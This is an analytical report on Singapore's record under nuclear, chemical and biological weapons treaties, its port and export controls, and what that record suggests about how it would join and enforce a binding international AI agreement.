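# Singapore's non-proliferation record and what it predicts about a binding AI agreement

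## What did Singapore sign up to, and why would that matter for AI?

Non-proliferation is the effort to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from states and groups that do not have them. It relies on a handful of treaties, inspectors who check that member states obey them, and customs officers and navies who look for parts and materials that weapons programmes have to buy abroad. Singapore, a city-state of about six million people on one of the world's busiest shipping routes, belongs to the main treaties on all three kinds of weapon. It also controls exports of sensitive goods and takes part in a voluntary scheme for stopping weapons shipments.

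Proposals for a binding limit on advanced AI often borrow from these treaties. No such agreement exists, but if states concluded one, Singapore would have to decide whether to join, and then whether to enforce it on its own companies and in its own port. Its conduct under the older treaties is evidence about both decisions, though stronger for one than the other.

### The bargain in a weapons treaty

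A government that joins a treaty against a weapon gives up an option and will want something back. The clearest case is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Santoro's survey of treaty membership in Southeast Asia, *ASEAN's WMD Scorecard* (2012), describes two main exchanges in the NPT. States without nuclear weapons agree not to make or acquire them. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, which the states that possess it must help to share, and the five recognised nuclear powers agree to negotiate towards disarmament. Santoro adds an unwritten exchange, in which each state is safer because most of its neighbours have made the same promise.

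The promise needs checking, because the technology that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. The NPT therefore requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) works the same way. Its members renounce chemical weapons, keep their chemical industries, and open the relevant plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, as Santoro points out, so an outsider can learn much less from a clean record under it.

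How much of a burden such a bargain places on a government depends on the facilities and materials in its country. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Singapore*, a country profile from a group that tracks state policy on nuclear weapons, lists no nuclear facilities, no production of fissile material, and no stocks of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Singapore has so little nuclear material that it qualifies for a small quantities protocol, an addition to the safeguards agreement that suspends most routine checks. The nuclear bargain therefore places little burden on Singapore, but the chemical one places more, since the country has a large chemical industry and the inspectors go into working plants.

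### Binding and voluntary commitments

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. According to AMP EID, a database of infectious disease law and policy that also tracks treaty membership, a signature subject to ratification expresses willingness to continue the process, while ratification establishes consent to be bound. A forecast that counts only signatures will therefore overestimate the commitment of governments that have signed but not ratified.

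President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) on 31 May 2003 as a way for states to cooperate in interdiction, which means stopping and searching ships, aircraft or cargo suspected of carrying prohibited goods. It has 112 members but no treaty, organisation or permanent staff, according to NTI's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)*. A state joins by endorsing a statement of principles, which the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* describes as non-binding. The principles call on participants to stay out of weapons-related trade with countries of concern and to let other states search their vessels on suspicion. Participants are also "encouraged", but not legally required, to review their legal powers, name a contact point and identify ships or aircraft that could help. The looseness was partly deliberate.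 The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* records that American policymakers wanted the arrangement to be informal and that other governments had early worries about sovereignty and free passage at sea.

A UN Security Council resolution can bind a state that never agreed to it. The example in this field is *Resolution 1540* (2004). Chatham House, a London policy institute, explains that the Council based the resolution on a finding that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace and security. That finding let the Council act under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to make binding rules. The resolution requires all states to refuse support to non-state actors who seek these weapons, to adopt and enforce effective laws against such actors, and to set up domestic controls to prevent proliferation. The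 Council also created a committee, at first for two years, to report on how states were carrying out these duties.

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that most delegations in the debate on resolution 1540 thought its substance important, but that most also had reservations about the Security Council legislating for every other UN member. The Council adopted the resolution on 28 April 2004, after seven months of negotiations. The resolution is binding on all UN members and the PSI is voluntary, but both started from much the same premise. The PSI's statement of principles (Proliferation Security Initiative, 2018) cites a Council declaration of January 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens peace, and Chatham House names that declaration as the precedent for resolution 1540.

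Singapore's membership of the PSI is a sign of willingness, because no law compelled it to join, but membership alone is weak evidence of performance. Singapore had no choice about being bound by resolution 1540, so only the quality of its laws and controls can be informative there. Treaties offer evidence of both willingness and performance. If the Security Council imposed a limit on AI, which any of its five permanent members could veto, Singapore would be bound automatically, and a forecast would only need to consider how well it would implement the limit.

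### The commitments and their dates

Singapore is party to seven treaties on weapons of mass destruction, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Disarmament* page, including two on nuclear terrorism and the physical protection of nuclear material. The commitments that matter most here are five of those treaties, the two agreements that give the IAEA its access, and the PSI.

| Commitment | Signed | Ratified | In force for Singapore |
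|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 5 February 1970 | 10 March 1976 | 10 March 1976 |
| BWC | 19 June 1972 | 2 December 1975 | 2 December 1975 |
| Safeguards agreement with the IAEA | 18 October 1977 | no separate date | 18 October 1977 |
| CWC | 14 January 1993 | 21 May 1997 | 20 June 1997 |
| Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty | December 1995 | 1997 | 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 14 January 1999 | 10 November 2001 | treaty not yet in force |
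| Additional Protocol (wider IAEA access) | 22 September 2005 | no separate date | 31 March 2008 |
| PSI (voluntary) | nothing to sign | nothing to ratify | taking part by August 2005 |

The NPT dates come from UK Parliament's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, and the BWC dates come from AMP EID. The IAEA publishes the dates of its own two agreements with Singapore. The dates for the chemical convention come from the OPCW's *Republic of Singapore* page, and those for the test ban come from the *Status of CTBT Signatures and Ratification*. Santoro and the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor provide the months and years for the SEANWFZ Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons out of Southeast Asia. The PSI has no equivalent of a ratification date, but the Singapore Ministry of Defence's *Singapore hosts Proliferation Security Initiative Exercise* (2005) reports that Singapore hosted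 about 2,000 personnel from 13 participating countries in August 2005.

Singapore ratified everything in the table that needed ratifying, but seldom quickly. After signing, it took six years to ratify the NPT, more than four for the CWC and nearly three for the test ban. Such delays are ordinary. According to UK Parliament's record, Japan signed the NPT two days before Singapore and ratified it three months after Singapore did, while Indonesia took more than nine years. Malaysia was faster and had ratified by the day the treaty entered into force. A lag of three to six years would still be serious in an AI agreement, because the technology could change beyond recognition after a state signed and before its first legal duty took effect.

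The test ban shows another way a state can consent to a treaty without being bound by it. The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 named states ratify it. These are the states that had power or research reactors when the negotiations ended. Santoro counted eight that had not ratified it by March 2012, including China and the United States. NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission* now lists 178 ratifications, but the treaty's organisation is still a preparatory commission. Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2016) called entry into force "long overdue" and urged the remaining states to ratify. This is a real diplomatic position, though an easy one to take because Singapore has no weapons to test.

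### A small state with a very large port

Singapore had 6.21 million people in June 2026, according to the National Population and Talent Division's *Overall Population* (2026). Its ministers have linked its size to its interest in non-proliferation. When the defence minister, Teo Chee Hean, opened the 2005 exercise, he said that "our size and vulnerability" made counter-proliferation a core security priority, as the armed forces' magazine Pioneer reported. A minister has every reason to say this at such an event, but the reasoning is plausible, because a single attack that a larger country would absorb could seriously damage a city-state. The same reasoning would apply to AI only if the government came to see advanced AI as a similarly serious danger.

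Singapore's port makes it more important to non-proliferation than its population would suggest. Most containers that arrive there are transhipped, meaning that cranes move them onto another ship bound for a third country. Zaqy (2021), in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Zaqy Mohamad*, put Singapore's share of the world's container transhipment at almost one-seventh. Gan (2026), in *DPM Gan Kim Yong at the Maersk's World Gateway II Opening Ceremony*, gave a higher figure of around one-fifth, without citing a source.

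Growth in the port's traffic does not easily explain the whole gap between a seventh and a fifth. The port's main operator handled 36.6 million standard container units in 2020, according to Zaqy, and the whole port handled 44.66 million in 2025, according to *Global maritime hub*, from Singapore's Ministry of Transport. An increase of that size would raise a one-seventh share to only about 17 per cent, even if transhipment everywhere else had not grown. The two ministers were probably using different counts, so their figures only place the share somewhere between a seventh and a fifth.

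Singapore's rank also depends on the measure. *Singapore overtaken by Ningbo-Zhoushan as second busiest container port in H1* (Tay, 2026) reports that the Chinese port handled more containers than Singapore in the first half of 2026. The margin was too small to settle the order for the full year. The Ministry of Transport still ranks Singapore first in the world for transhipment, which is the measure that matters for proliferation because a buyer could use a port where cargo changes ships to hide where a shipment comes from or where it is going. *Risks to Singapore as Busiest Transshipment Hub in World* (The Straits Times, 2025) reports that 90 per cent of the containers Singapore handled in 2024 were headed elsewhere.

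### Four things the record might predict

Singapore could join a binding AI agreement and still not fully carry it out, because a government can take one step and balk at the next. Joining begins with a signature, while carrying out the agreement means at least passing a law, enforcing it at the port and possibly giving up something Singapore wants.

Signing is the easiest to observe, and the table suggests that Singapore usually signs. One exception is the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). Singapore voted in favour of negotiating it and took part in the talks, but abstained on the result. It is now the only member of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, that has not signed. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which favours Singapore joining, judges that it could do so without changing its conduct. A forecast for AI therefore cannot rest only on how much an agreement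 would require Singapore to change.

Domestic law is the next test, because a treaty binds the state but not its companies and residents until a statute applies it to them. This test looks at how completely Singapore turned each promise into offences, permits and inspection powers, and which agency it put in charge. For chemical weapons it chose Singapore Customs, which the OPCW lists as the national authority for the convention. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs also describes Singapore as the first country in Southeast Asia with a stringent system of export controls on strategic goods, which cover weapons and the equipment and technology for making them.

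A statute has no effect at the port until officers enforce it. At the 2025 rate, the port handles about 122,000 container units a day, so officers can stop only a few. They have to decide which ones, on what information, and how much to slow a business that depends on speed. Most of the cargo was made abroad for buyers abroad, so a search often benefits another country while Singapore bears the delay. An AI agreement that covered advanced chips would raise the same problem. Evidence from the port, which a list of treaties leaves out, is likely to be the part of Singapore's record most relevant to AI.

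Singapore's nuclear commitments provide almost no evidence of whether it would give up something it wants, because it had no weapons programme to close and no reactor to open to inspectors. Santoro found that Indonesia was the only ASEAN state that had ever set out to acquire nuclear weapons, briefly in the 1960s. Singapore's position on AI is different. On the same Ministry of Foreign Affairs page that lists the weapons treaties, it commits to the "responsible development and use" of AI in the military domain and names greater precision and better situational awareness among the benefits. This wording implies that Singapore expects to use the technology. How much of that use it would have to give up depends on the limits an agreement set.

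## Which nuclear treaties has Singapore accepted, and which has it declined?

Singapore has accepted the NPT, the fullest inspection terms that the IAEA asks of ordinary members, a regional nuclear-weapon-free zone and the ban on nuclear tests. It has declined the TPNW, the 2017 treaty that outlaws nuclear weapons. None of the treaties it accepted required it to stop anything it was doing, so the useful evidence is how it prepared to carry them out and why it declined the TPNW.

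### Safeguards for a state with little to inspect

Safeguards work much like an audit. A government declares its nuclear material, keeps accounts of it and reports changes, and inspectors compare the accounts with what they find on site. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities and other locations worldwide. However, Santoro notes that an ordinary safeguards agreement limits the agency's verification to the material and activities that a state has declared.

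When Singapore signed its safeguards agreement in 1977, it also concluded a small quantities protocol because it had very little to declare. Koh writes in *Singapore's Safeguards Experience* that the country has no research reactor and that its power stations burn natural gas and oil. Koh directed the national centre for radiation protection, whose daily work concerned radiation in hospitals, laboratories and factories.

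The IAEA had standardised this protocol in 1974. As the IAEA explains, the original text suspended the state's duty to send an initial report on all its nuclear material and the agency's right to carry out verification in the country. A state received this lighter treatment because it had almost no material, but the agency then had no means of confirming that. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original text was a weakness in the system and approved a revised version, which restored both the reporting requirement and the right to verify.

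Singapore kept the original terms until 31 March 2008. The IAEA's *Agreement of 18 October 1977 between Singapore and the Agency* (2008) shows that the revised terms took effect that day, when the agency received Singapore's letter of acceptance. Singapore's clean nuclear record for its first three decades under safeguards therefore depended largely on its own assurances. The IAEA no longer draws a yearly conclusion about states that keep the original terms, and 15 states still kept them in 2024.

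The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA more information and access to more places, so that inspectors can look for material and activities that a government has not declared. Singapore's extra reporting includes a quarterly declaration on dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and weapons uses. Singapore Customs supplies the import and export data for this declaration, according to Koh.

By the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Singapore is therefore no longer unusual in having both. In 2012 it still was, at least in its region, where Santoro found the Additional Protocol in force in only three of the ten ASEAN countries.

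### Thirty months from signature to legal duty

Singapore signed the Additional Protocol in September 2005 but did not bring it into force until March 2008. Koh's timeline accounts for most of the interval. In October 2005 the environment ministry began chairing a working group of the foreign, home affairs, defence and trade ministries, the Attorney-General's Chambers, Singapore Customs, and the environment and health regulators. After several meetings the group decided to ask the IAEA for help. Officials travelled to the agency in September 2006 to settle a programme, and an IAEA advisory mission visited Singapore from 4 to 8 December to review its laws and controls on nuclear material.

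The mission found that Singapore needed new legal powers over nuclear material, which it could create by amending its Radiation Protection Act or passing a separate law. It needed no new powers over dual-use equipment, because its 2003 export control law, the Strategic Goods Control Act, already met the Additional Protocol's requirements. The advisers also suggested that Singapore consider accepting the Additional Protocol and the revised small quantities protocol together, which it later did.

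In July 2007 Singapore replaced its Radiation Protection Act with a new version. The new act let the government collect information to pass to the IAEA and inspect declared and undeclared sites, and it set out the powers of national and IAEA inspectors. In the same month the National Environment Agency opened the centre that Koh directed, which combined the scattered controls on radioactive and nuclear matters in one office. Ratification followed nine months later.

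Nobody in Singapore owned a reactor or a fuel plant, so no industry had much to lose from the protocol. The delay was administrative. Fourteen months passed between the first working group meeting and the arrival of the advisers, and the new statute took another seven. If an AI agreement required inspection powers over private data centres, Singapore would have to legislate more and consult more companies. Thirty months is therefore a sensible first guess for such an agreement, and possibly an optimistic one. But Singapore faced no deadline in 2005 and could probably move faster under pressure.

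The order of the steps is more encouraging than their speed, because Singapore changed its law and set up the responsible office before it accepted the duty. Officials therefore had the powers they needed on the first day. They sent the first declaration on 18 April 2008, less than three weeks after the protocol took effect, along with a request to exempt some material, mostly depleted uranium, from safeguards. The IAEA agreed to the request within a month. Koh's account is an official's list of milestones and leaves out any arguments between ministries, but the IAEA's records confirm the dates the agreements took effect.

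### What the inspectors have found

IAEA inspectors visited Singapore in August 2009, about seventeen months after the Additional Protocol took effect. The visit took place under an article that lets a state invite the agency to places its declarations don't cover, to help show that it is hiding nothing. According to Koh, the inspectors found no diversion of nuclear material and no undeclared research into the nuclear fuel cycle.

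Each year, the IAEA also publishes one of two conclusions for each state with both agreements in force. The stronger one, called the "broader conclusion", is that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. The weaker one covers only declared material, while the agency continues to evaluate whether anything undeclared exists. For 2024, the IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 states and the weaker one for 61.

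The agency's summary doesn't name the states in these totals, but Singapore must be in one of the two groups. Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards that year, it drew no conclusion for 15. All 15 had the original small quantities protocol, which Singapore had replaced in 2008. The totals for 2025 were similar. The EU told the agency's board in June 2026 that 75 states had the broader conclusion and 63 others were still being evaluated.

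Either conclusion is favourable to Singapore. It is fair evidence that Singapore has no hidden weapons programme, which few people suspected, but poor evidence of how Singapore would behave with inspectors at a site it valued. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer test of that because it sends inspectors into working plants.

### The Southeast Asian zone

The SEANWFZ Treaty goes further than the NPT because it also covers what other states do on a member's territory. Singapore's prime minister, Goh Chok Tong, signed it in Bangkok on 15 December 1995 with the leaders of the nine other countries in the zone. The *1995 Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* (Centre for International Law, 1995) has one list of restrictions on a member's own conduct anywhere in the world and another on what it may allow other states to do on its territory, and the two lists differ in one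 place.

| Activity with nuclear weapons | Singapore's own conduct, anywhere | Other states' conduct in Singapore's territory |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, making, acquiring, possessing or controlling them | banned | Singapore must not allow it |
| Stationing them | banned | Singapore must not allow it |
| Transporting them | banned | no ban; Singapore decides on ship and aircraft visits |
| Testing or using them | banned | Singapore must not allow it |

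Members also promise not to dump radioactive waste at sea within the zone and not to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to other countries except under IAEA safeguards.

The treaty has its own control system in addition to the IAEA's. Each member must report any significant event on its territory that affects the treaty, and must promptly answer another member's request to clear up a doubt. If doubts remain, a member can ask for a fact-finding mission. An executive committee, with one senior official from each country, then has three weeks to decide whether the request is in order, without the accuser or the accused taking part. The committee appoints three IAEA inspectors who are nationals of neither state, and the proposed date for the mission must be within three weeks of when the host receives the request.

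The host must give the inspectors prompt, unimpeded access to the site, though it may protect sensitive installations and unrelated confidential data. The committee then decides whether the host broke the treaty, by a two-thirds majority if its members cannot reach consensus. If the breach continues, the zone's foreign ministers can take the matter as far as the UN Security Council.

These terms are demanding on paper. A neighbour could bring foreign inspectors into Singapore in about six weeks, and Singapore would have no vote on whether the request was valid. The treaty allows no reservations, so a state cannot join and exempt itself from particular articles. A member may withdraw only after another member commits a serious breach, and must give a year's notice. Singapore has shown that it will accept intrusive checks by its neighbours, at least on an activity it has no wish to pursue.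 It would surely want the provision for sensitive sites and confidential data again in an AI agreement, because inspectors would be near commercial secrets.

### Ship visits

The gap in the table is deliberate. The treaty defines "station" as to deploy, emplace, implant, install, stockpile or store, and most of those words describe something more lasting than a port call. Article 7 lets each member decide, once notified, whether to allow visits by foreign ships and aircraft. The Centre for International Law's copy of the treaty doesn't require the visitor to declare its weapons or the host to ask about them.

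This freedom matters to Singapore because US Navy ships visit regularly. The United States has long refused to confirm or deny whether a ship carries nuclear weapons, so a host that insisted on an answer would in effect be turning ships away. New Zealand did this in 1985, and the United States suspended its alliance obligations towards it the following year. Few visiting ships would be carrying nuclear weapons, since the US Navy took them off its surface ships in the early 1990s. The clause mainly protects the visits, by letting Singapore host ships without asking whether they carry nuclear weapons.

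Singapore therefore joined a strict regional treaty without disturbing its most important defence relationship. It would probably seek similar flexibility in an AI agreement, such as a clause letting each member decide how to treat foreign-owned computing on its territory. Without such a clause, the agreement would require a concession that Singapore did not have to make under the SEANWFZ Treaty.

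### Promises the large powers have not matched

Under a protocol to the SEANWFZ Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers would promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members or anywhere inside it. None had signed when Santoro wrote in 2012. They mainly objected that the zone includes its members' exclusive economic zones, which reach up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and so might restrict the movement of the nuclear powers' warships. ASEAN announced a tentative deal with the five in November 2011, but the dispute continued.

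Singapore has looked for ways around the deadlock. Gafoor (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor, Permanent Representative of the Republic of Singapore*, told a preparatory meeting for the NPT's review conference that Singapore would keep exploring whether willing nuclear powers could sign the protocol one at a time, provided they did so without reservations and confirmed this in writing. At the conference a year later, Gafoor (2026), in a statement with the same title, repeated the call for signature and ratification without reservations and promised to keep engaging all five powers, but did not mention the one-at-a-time option. Singapore has followed the zone's rules since 1997 without the security guarantee that the protocol would bring.

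Similarly, the test ban still awaits ratification by some of the 44 states whose consent it needs. Singapore is not one of the 44, and Santoro points out that Indonesia and Vietnam are the only ASEAN members that are. Indonesia insisted for years that the United States ratify first, then dropped the condition and ratified in 2012. Singapore, which had no such leverage, had ratified in 2001 without waiting for other states.

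The prospects for the test ban have worsened since. In *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Lederer (2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. She also counts Russia among the states that refuse to ratify the treaty. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. In April 2026 Gafoor regretted "recent developments and statements by public officials" that put the treaty at risk, without naming a country.

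In both cases Singapore bound itself, or tried to, before the great powers did. It would not stay out of an AI agreement just because they had not joined, provided the agreement placed little burden on it.

### The treaty Singapore declined

Singapore's position on the TPNW is harder to explain. It backed and joined the negotiations, but abstained when the conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, it has also abstained on the annual UN resolutions about the treaty since then, through 2025. It still sent observers to all three meetings of the treaty's members, in 2022, 2023 and 2025, although its delegation made no statement at the third.

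Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that 101 countries have joined the treaty or are in the process of joining, and that its first review conference opened in New York that week. The nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, as did the countries that rely on American nuclear weapons for defence, including Japan, South Korea, Australia and the members of NATO. Singapore has no formal alliance with the United States, so it lacks the allies' reason for staying away. Every other ASEAN member has signed the treaty.

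Singapore's stated reasons are brief. In October 2025 its delegation told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that its concerns "were not fully addressed" when the conference adopted the treaty, and that the treaty should not affect states' rights and obligations under "other treaties and agreements". The first point refers to a negotiation that Singapore feels it lost. The second is a legal worry about overlap, presumably mainly with the NPT, which Singapore's diplomats regularly call the cornerstone of the whole system.

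The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor rates Singapore compatible with every prohibition in the treaty's first article, from developing and possessing nuclear weapons to threatening their use, helping others with them and hosting them. Singapore would therefore not have to change anything to comply. The Monitor campaigns for the treaty, but its finding is hard to dispute because Singapore has no nuclear weapons, no nuclear facilities and no foreign warheads on its soil. The other ASEAN countries are all members of the NPT too, and none found that its existing obligations prevented it from signing.

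If Singapore's conduct is no obstacle to joining the treaty, it must have another reason for staying out. Its leaders may see some value in nuclear deterrence. In September 2025 the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that the prospect of mutual destruction had deterred the use of nuclear weapons in the Cold War, though with "a few close shaves". He was describing history rather than stating policy, but a convinced abolitionist would probably not have said this. The nuclear powers' rejection of the treaty alone does not explain Singapore's position, because they have also stayed out of the SEANWFZ protocol and Singapore still belongs to that zone.

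Defence ties are the likelier explanation. The TPNW forbids its members to assist or encourage anyone in a prohibited activity, and it has no equivalent of the SEANWFZ Treaty's clause on ship visits. A lawyer could argue that a port that supplies and repairs American warships is assisting a nuclear-armed navy. The Monitor's rating implies that it is not, but a cautious government might prefer to avoid the dispute, especially when Washington opposes the treaty. Singapore's reference to "other treaties and agreements" would fit this explanation, but Singapore named no particular agreement, so the explanation remains an inference.

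In a speech in April 2026, Gafoor set out what Singapore supports instead. He asked the nuclear powers for time-bound, transparent, irreversible and verifiable reductions, and urged countries outside the NPT to join it. He also called for the test ban to enter into force and for early talks on a verifiable treaty against producing fissile material for weapons (the plutonium and enriched uranium that fuel a nuclear explosion). He did not mention the TPNW. These steps leave the present system in place and put most of the burden on states that have nuclear weapons or might want them.

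Gafoor also argued in the speech that Iran's safeguards obligations remain legally binding despite the conflict in the Persian Gulf, and that Iran may not make them depend on political demands. It is easy to be strict about another country's obligations, but this position is consistent with Singapore's habit of preparing its own laws before it accepts a duty.

If Singapore declined to join the TPNW mainly because of its defence ties with the United States, it would be unlikely to sign an AI agreement that Washington opposed, even if the terms were mild.

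### What nuclear power would change

Singapore's nuclear promises require it to give up little because it has no nuclear industry, but the government is now studying whether to build one. *How small modular reactors put nuclear energy back on the table* (Ang, 2026) dates the change in attitude toward nuclear power to March 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine was deepening a global energy crisis. Singapore depends on imported natural gas and aims for net-zero carbon emissions by 2050. It is interested in advanced designs, including small modular reactors, which are much smaller than conventional nuclear plants.

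The first binding step was a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires such a "123 Agreement" before significant nuclear trade. Balakrishnan and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, signed Singapore's on 31 July 2024, as AFP's *Singapore, US sign civil nuclear cooperation pact* (2024) reports. The agreement runs for 30 years and makes it easier for Singapore to obtain detailed information on export-controlled American nuclear technology.

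In return, Singapore took on further duties, which its Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the US SG 123 Agreement* (2024) lists in broad terms: peaceful use only, adherence to IAEA standards, and limits on enriching, reprocessing or passing on what the United States supplies. Enrichment and reprocessing are the two routes to material for a bomb. US law sets nine non-proliferation criteria for every such agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, so Singapore had limited room to bargain over the terms. The agreement took effect on 12 December 2024, after the US Congress reviewed it.

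Singapore again gave up nothing it was using. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, stressed that the government had signed the agreement to build expertise and had not decided to adopt nuclear energy. The agreement resembles a possible AI bargain more closely than the NPT does, because one powerful supplier controlled a technology that Singapore wanted to understand, and Singapore accepted legal limits in exchange for access. The United States also controls exports of advanced AI chips, so a similar exchange could make an AI agreement attractive to Singapore for reasons largely unrelated to safety.

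Preparations for nuclear energy have quickened since. In July 2025 the government launched the Singapore Nuclear Research and Safety Institute, which studies nuclear safety and helps officials assess reactor technologies. In May 2026 it announced that it would begin the first phase of an IAEA review of its readiness for nuclear energy (Tan, *Small modular nuclear reactors*, 2026). The IAEA mission is due in 2027. AsiaOne's *Singapore appoints nuclear energy consultants ahead of watchdog review* (2026) describes preparations in 19 areas covered by the agency's framework, and World Nuclear News' *Singapore looks to develop nuclear energy expertise* (2026) reports new government schemes to train staff. Ministers have kept the decision open. The energy minister's position in November was that there was "no option off the table", as AsiaOne's article of that title (2026) reports.

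If Singapore built a nuclear reactor, the agreements it has already accepted would place new obligations on it. It would no longer qualify for the small quantities protocol and would have to account for its fuel to visiting inspectors. The SEANWFZ Treaty would require a rigorous safety assessment to IAEA standards before the programme began, and any other member could ask to see the assessment, except for commercial and security secrets. That right could matter because the region is densely populated, and neighbouring states with people living close to the reactor would have good reason to use it.

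If Singapore built a reactor, it would also join new treaties. It belongs to the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the two conventions on nuclear accidents, but it has not joined the convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste or any of the listed treaties on compensation for nuclear damage, according to an IAEA list updated in February 2026. Singapore has already committed itself in principle to the kind of duties these treaties contain. Tang (2026), in *Statement by Ms Jophie Tang*, told the NPT conference in May that states' rights to nuclear energy "cannot be viewed separately" from their responsibility for safety and security. With a reactor, Singapore would have to apply that principle to a plant it had paid for and relied on for electricity. How it treated inspectors there would be better evidence of how it would act under an AI agreement than anything in its nuclear record so far.

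## How does Singapore carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention?

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, OPCW inspectors visit private chemical plants in Singapore, which wants the industry to prosper. The OPCW (2017) called the industry "advanced and expanding" after its director-general visited the country.

### The trade before the treaty

In the early 1980s no international controls covered exports of chemicals with both civilian and military uses, and Iraq, which used chemical weapons in its war with Iran, took advantage of this. UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq, found that about 95 per cent of the precursors, or ingredients, for Iraq's chemical weapons came from abroad. UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005) describes how Iraq moved much of its buying to countries without export controls after some governments began to license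 exports in 1984. Brokers used false certificates naming other countries as the users, and freight handlers moved the goods from ship to ship to hide their destination. Iraq obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors in this way.

Some accounts name a Singapore-based trading firm as a major supplier to Iraq. UNMOVIC's published work neither confirms nor refutes this, because *Iraq's Procurement Activities* deliberately omits the names of supplier countries, companies and individuals. Much of the public information on suppliers comes from Iraq. The New York Times' *The Means to Make the Poisons Came From the West* (2003) relied on import data that Iraq gave UN inspectors in the late 1990s and reconfirmed in 2002.

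JTA's *U.S. Firms Linked to Shipment of Lethal Chemicals to Mideast* reports that American officials charged two men with illegally exporting thiodiglycol, which they believed was going to Iraq. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in ink and textile dyes, but a ton of it also yields at least a ton of mustard gas. The shipments took roundabout routes through Greece, Pakistan and Singapore. The report doesn't accuse any Singapore company, and the cargo could have passed through the port without anyone there knowing what it was for.

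### The chemicals the treaty covers

The convention has to keep thiodiglycol away from weapons makers while still letting dye makers use it. It therefore divides the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules, based on how closely a chemical is tied to weapons and how much industry needs it (OPCW, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*, 2025). A fourth category, unscheduled discrete organic chemicals, covers most other carbon compounds. Few of these are weapons ingredients, but a plant that makes them in bulk may also be able to make more dangerous chemicals.

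The examples below come from Singapore's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 2000* (2000), and the inspection terms come from Singapore Customs' *Inspections*.

| Category | Peaceful use | Examples | Plants open to routine inspection | Minimum notice | Length of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | little or none | sarin, VX, mustard gas | all declared plants | 24 hours | as long as required |
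| Schedule 2 | some, in modest volumes | thiodiglycol | those above a limit that varies by chemical | 48 hours | up to 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | extensive, in large volumes | phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | those making over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | up to 24 hours |
| Unscheduled discrete organic chemicals | ordinary industry | most other carbon compounds | those making over 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | up to 24 hours |

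### One plant, from licence to final report

A company in Singapore that wants to make textile dye from thiodiglycol needs a licence from Singapore Customs, the national authority for the convention, before it processes or consumes the chemical. It also needs a licence to import it. Customs officers visit the plant before they grant the licence, to check the application and explain how to prepare for an OPCW inspection. The company must renew the licence each year. The deadline to apply for 2027 is 31 December 2026, according to Singapore Customs' *Chemical Weapons Convention Overview*.

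The company then makes two declarations a year. Under the timetable in Singapore Customs' guide for applicants, the company states by 15 September what it expects to do with the chemical, and by 31 January what it did in the previous year. Customs uses this information to prepare Singapore's own declarations to the OPCW.

The OPCW can select the plant for a routine inspection if its use of thiodiglycol exceeded the limit in any of the past three years, or will exceed it next year. Customs tells the company the purpose of the inspection, the expected dates and how many people will come. Customs officers also make a preparatory visit to settle practical questions, which leaves little time to spare when the notice is only 48 hours.

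The inspection starts with a briefing on the plant's operations. Company staff then give the inspectors a tour, which can include the reactors, waste treatment area, warehouse, workshops, laboratories and medical facility. The inspectors compare the company's records with its declaration and may take samples to confirm that the plant holds no undeclared scheduled chemicals. Customs officers act as intermediaries throughout, partly to protect the company's confidential information.

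After a routine inspection, the OPCW shares a draft of its preliminary findings with Singapore Customs and the company, and both can ask for clarification. The company gets back every document it provided, and the OPCW later sends a final report. Singapore Customs tells companies that routine inspections are "cooperative in nature and are not investigative".

A routine inspection can expose a company's false declaration, but it is unlikely to find a workshop that never applied for a licence. Finding one depends on Singapore's own officers, who can demand information from anyone likely to have it and can search premises with a magistrate's warrant.

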